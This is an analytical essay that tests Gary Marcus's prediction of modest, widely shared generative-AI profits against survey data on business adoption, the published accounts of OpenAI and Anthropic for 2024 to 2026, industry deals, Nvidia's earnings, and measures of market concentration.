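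Poor returns do not seem to have made companies give up on AI. In the same survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 75% of executives expected their companies to use AI over the next three years, more than the 69% that already did. One reason may be that much of the use is light and cheap. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a few dozen chatbot subscriptions may cost too little for anyone to consider canceling them.

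Light use is the best argument for still calling adoption modest in 2026. The 2026 paper by Bonney and colleagues reports that, in the Census data from last winter, workers used AI at 23% of companies, and 65% of those companies limited it to three or fewer tasks. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* examined use by task and found that at least a fifth of workers used AI for more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half used it for less than 3%. In May 2026, Garcia Luna still called companies' use of AI "largely experimental". Marcus could fairly say this is what he meant by proofs of concept. But a company that has used AI for the same three tasks since 2024 is no longer running a trial, even if the tasks are small.

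The share of companies using AI has risen during 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the national rate at 17% to 20% between December and early May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, reports 24.6% in early October and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1. Between those two readings, the bureau changed its wording again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI, but the new name has had little visible effect so far. Payment records give a higher figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product. Ramp's customers are not typical of American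 companies, and the figure doesn't show how many of them renewed.

This growth is evidence against Marcus's suggestion in August 2023 that most customers might quickly become discouraged. If most early adopters had regretted trying AI, other companies would probably have heard about it and held back, but more have joined every few months. Later growth doesn't change how many companies were using AI in 2024, however, and it doesn't prove that their early projects survived, because the products have changed so much. A company that adopted a customer-service chatbot in 2024, abandoned it in 2025 and bought a coding agent in 2026 would count as an AI user in both 2024 and 2026.

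## Were profits small and widely shared?

Marcus's forecast of "modest profits, split 7-10 ways" could be right about the size of the profits and wrong about their division, or the reverse. Both parts are easier to check now than at the end of 2024 because the accounts of the two best-known model developers have since become public.

### What the developers earned in 2024

OpenAI is still a private company, but in 2026 Ed Zitron, a writer about as skeptical of the AI business as Marcus, saw its audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by Zitron, reported 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, costs of $12.48 billion and an operating loss of $8.78 billion.

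That operating loss is bigger than most people knew when Marcus graded his own forecast. Press estimates in late 2024 put OpenAI's loss at about $5 billion. The accounts also show a net loss of $5.09 billion, but only after OpenAI assigned another $3.74 billion of losses to "noncontrolling members capital", a term Zitron couldn't interpret. The operating loss is the better measure because it doesn't depend on which investors bear the loss.

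Anthropic disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed when it applied to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024. An earlier draft of the filing put the 2024 operating loss at $2.98 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Dina (2026) in *We must pay Google the difference*.

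Together the two companies took in about $4.1 billion and lost $11.8 billion, so they spent nearly four dollars for every dollar of revenue. Google and Meta did not report separately what they made or lost on their models, and Meta was giving its models away. For developers as a group to have broken even, the others would have had to make almost $12 billion in profit, and nothing suggests that they did.

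A loss of $11.8 billion is not a modest profit. Taken literally, the forecast was too optimistic.

The forecast is closest to literally true if one leaves out the cost of developing the models. OpenAI's "cost of revenue", mostly the computing needed to serve customers, was $2.65 billion. That left $1.05 billion, or 28% of revenue, before research, marketing and administration, and most people would call that modest. But research and development alone cost $7.81 billion, and a developer that stopped spending on it would soon have only outdated models to sell. Marcus had also counted training among the costs that would keep OpenAI from making money.

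### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

In his review, Marcus wrote that at least three companies had been "quasi-acquired", but he didn't name them. Three deals from 2024 fit that description. In each, a large technology company hired a start-up's leaders and paid to license its technology, while the start-up stayed nominally independent.

Microsoft made the first of these deals on March 19, nine days after Marcus's tweet. It hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the chatbot company Inflection, along with most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million. Willison had just counted Inflection's model among four that were near or above GPT-4's level. Britain's competition authority later treated the deal as a merger and cleared it.

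In June, Amazon hired the chief executive and several other founders of Adept, which was developing AI that could operate ordinary office software. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million to license Adept's technology. In August, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Marcus's remark that investors made relatively little profit fits the first two deals. Inflection's investors reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in, and Adept's roughly broke even. Character.AI's investors did much better, since the deal valued their shares at about two and a half times the price in its March 2023 funding round.

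These deals support Marcus's view that training competitive models was a hard way to make money. But they are evidence against profits being split evenly, because three start-ups gave up much of their ability to compete and their leaders joined three of the richest companies in the world.

### Whose profits count

Nvidia sells most of the chips developers use to train and run their models. Its fiscal year 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, nearly matches calendar 2024. That year, Nvidia had revenue of $130.5 billion, an operating profit of $81.5 billion and a net profit of $72.9 billion. Data centers brought in 88% of the revenue, though customers used some data center chips for work other than generative AI.

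OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined operating loss of $11.8 billion. Adding Nvidia turns that into a profit of about $70 billion, all of it from Nvidia. Habryka counted chip makers and Marcus excluded them, which is why they could disagree completely about the same year.

The case for counting Nvidia is that the tweet didn't exclude any company and that generative AI was the main reason for Nvidia's boom. Someone who read the tweet as investment advice would have missed Nvidia, whose share price more than doubled in 2024.

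The case for leaving Nvidia out is stronger. Marcus argued that developers with similar models would have to cut their prices while paying a lot for chips. Chips are expensive partly because Nvidia has few serious competitors, so if he was right, Nvidia should have high profits. Those profits are also a poor measure of whether customers paid enough for AI to cover its cost, because much of Nvidia's revenue came from investors, or from what large technology companies earned on advertising and ordinary software.

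The cloud companies' AI profits are harder to judge because Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, disclosed some information about AI revenue but gave no profit figures. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that its AI business had passed $13 billion in annualized revenue (one month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year), up 175% from a year earlier. Amazon put the annualized revenue of its AI cloud business at several billion dollars. Alphabet said in July 2024 that AI products for cloud customers had already brought in billions.

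Adding cloud revenue to developers' revenue would also count some money twice. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Zitron, more than OpenAI's entire revenue of $13.07 billion. Anything Microsoft earned on those payments added to OpenAI's loss.

The developers as a group made no profit, and if Nvidia is included, it made nearly all of the profit. Neither result matches the forecast of a seven-to-ten-way split. Including the cloud companies would add at most a few large firms.

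### How evenly developers shared the revenue

The developers had no combined profit, so the only way to test the second claim is to use revenue instead. Revenue is an imperfect substitute because a company with a tenth of the revenue might one day earn more than a tenth of the profit, or none.

Economists often measure how divided a market is by its effective number of firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If seven firms each have a seventh of the market, the squares add up to one seventh and the effective number is 7. The number is lower when some firms are much larger than others, so ten firms of very unequal size may count as only two or three.

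In 2024 OpenAI had 90.6% of the two companies' combined revenue and Anthropic had 9.4%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.829, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of 1.2 companies.

This calculation leaves out every other developer, and with only two firms the result can't exceed 2. But adding more firms doesn't bring it close to 7. If eight other developers had each earned as much as Anthropic, the effective number would be 3.4. That assumption is generous, since several of them were tiny businesses. If one of those eight, say Google, had instead earned as much from its models as OpenAI did, the number would be 3.8.

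Marcus's forecast does better among business customers alone. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result, surveyed 600 American technology buyers in 2024. It put OpenAI's share of the enterprise market at 34% and Anthropic's at 24%. With those two shares, the effective number can be at most 5.8, and only if countless tiny suppliers split the rest. Menlo's November 2025 survey put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on models at 40%, which limits the effective number to 6.25 however many competitors Anthropic has.

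Several companies had a noticeable share of business customers in 2024, but even by the measure most favorable to Marcus, the market was far from split seven ways. Sales were probably uneven, even though the models were similar, because ChatGPT was already a household name and most people who wanted a chatbot had no reason to compare it with others.

### Why revenue grew while prices fell

Marcus expected price wars to keep revenue down, and the price wars did happen. AI developers charge software companies by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output. By August, GPT-4o, a model at least as good, cost $2.50 and $10, a cut of 75% for input and 67% for output. In October, Google lowered the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 64% for input and 52% for output on all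 but very long requests.

Chinese companies made deeper cuts, though the deepest were mostly on lighter models. In May 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million input tokens. Alibaba then cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and within hours Baidu made two of its own free, though not its best ones. Alibaba cut the input price of its top model by 67%, about as much as OpenAI did.

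OpenAI's revenue still grew fast, partly because most of it came from ChatGPT rather than from selling tokens. In September 2024 the New York Times, citing documents for investors, reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion of that year's $3.7 billion in revenue. Most of the ChatGPT revenue came from subscriptions. The standard subscription cost $20 a month throughout the year, and in December OpenAI added one for $200 a month.

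Customers who did pay by the token bought far more tokens. Anthropic's revenue rose more than ninefold in 2024. If its average price had halved, that growth would have required customers to use about nineteen times as many tokens. Marcus's argument depends on demand staying roughly flat as prices fall, but demand grew.

Developers could also charge more for better models. In November 2024, Anthropic released a new version of Haiku, its cheapest model, at four times the price of the old one, citing the model's greater ability. The best available model has not become cheaper either, although the price of any given level of ability has collapsed. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo cost the same for input and less for output.

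The gap between OpenAI's revenue and its cost of revenue grew from 28% of revenue in 2024 to 43% in 2025. It should have shrunk if competition were pushing prices down to the cost of answering requests. OpenAI lost money in both years mainly because it spent so much on developing its next models. Marcus was right that developers would have to keep spending heavily, but price wars explain less of the losses than he expected.

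### Revenue and losses in late 2026

Revenue has since grown far beyond anything that one could call modest. Profits have not kept up.

| Period | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | Effective number, these two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7bn | −$8.8bn | $0.4bn | −$3.0bn | 1.2 |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | −$20.9bn | $4.6bn | −$8.1bn | 1.6 |
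| Third quarter of 2026 | about $10bn | −$10.9bn, before stock pay | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | 1.9 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) estimates OpenAI's latest loss from profit margins that the Wall Street Journal reported. The estimate excludes the shares that OpenAI gives its employees as pay, which cost another $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With those shares included, OpenAI and Anthropic lost about $14 billion in three months, more than they lost in all of 2024. OpenAI's loss shrank relative to its sales, from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

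Anthropic is the first serious exception to Marcus's expectation. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. Parekh attributes the profit to computing costs, which fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents. These costs rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, largely because Anthropic rented expensive capacity at short notice. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but without about $2 billion in charges for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

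Its net loss looks much worse, at $23.3 billion for the quarter, but Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of that to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Investors can exchange such notes for shares, so the notes become more valuable as the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. The net loss is therefore not proof that selling models loses money.

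Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. That is a reasonable description of its cash position, but cash flow excludes what employees receive in shares. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that it expects losses to continue.

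The price war has continued too. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced its growth by about a tenth.

The revenue is still far from evenly split. The effective number of companies is 1.9, which reflects that OpenAI and Anthropic are now closer in size than in 2024, when OpenAI was much larger. Google does not disclose what it earns from its models, but if it earned as much as OpenAI, the effective number for all three would be 2.8. Anthropic's competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft also benefit from part of its success, since nearly half its revenue passes through their marketplaces.

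Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, however. Its share of their combined revenue rose from 9% in 2024 to 26% in 2025 and 63% in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI could hardly have lost its lead so quickly if it had much of a moat. Sacra notes that many companies use both suppliers and move work between them as new models come out. The contract-review company Spellbook, for example, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Marcus had good reason to expect customers to switch, but so far most of their money has moved between two developers instead of spreading across seven to ten.
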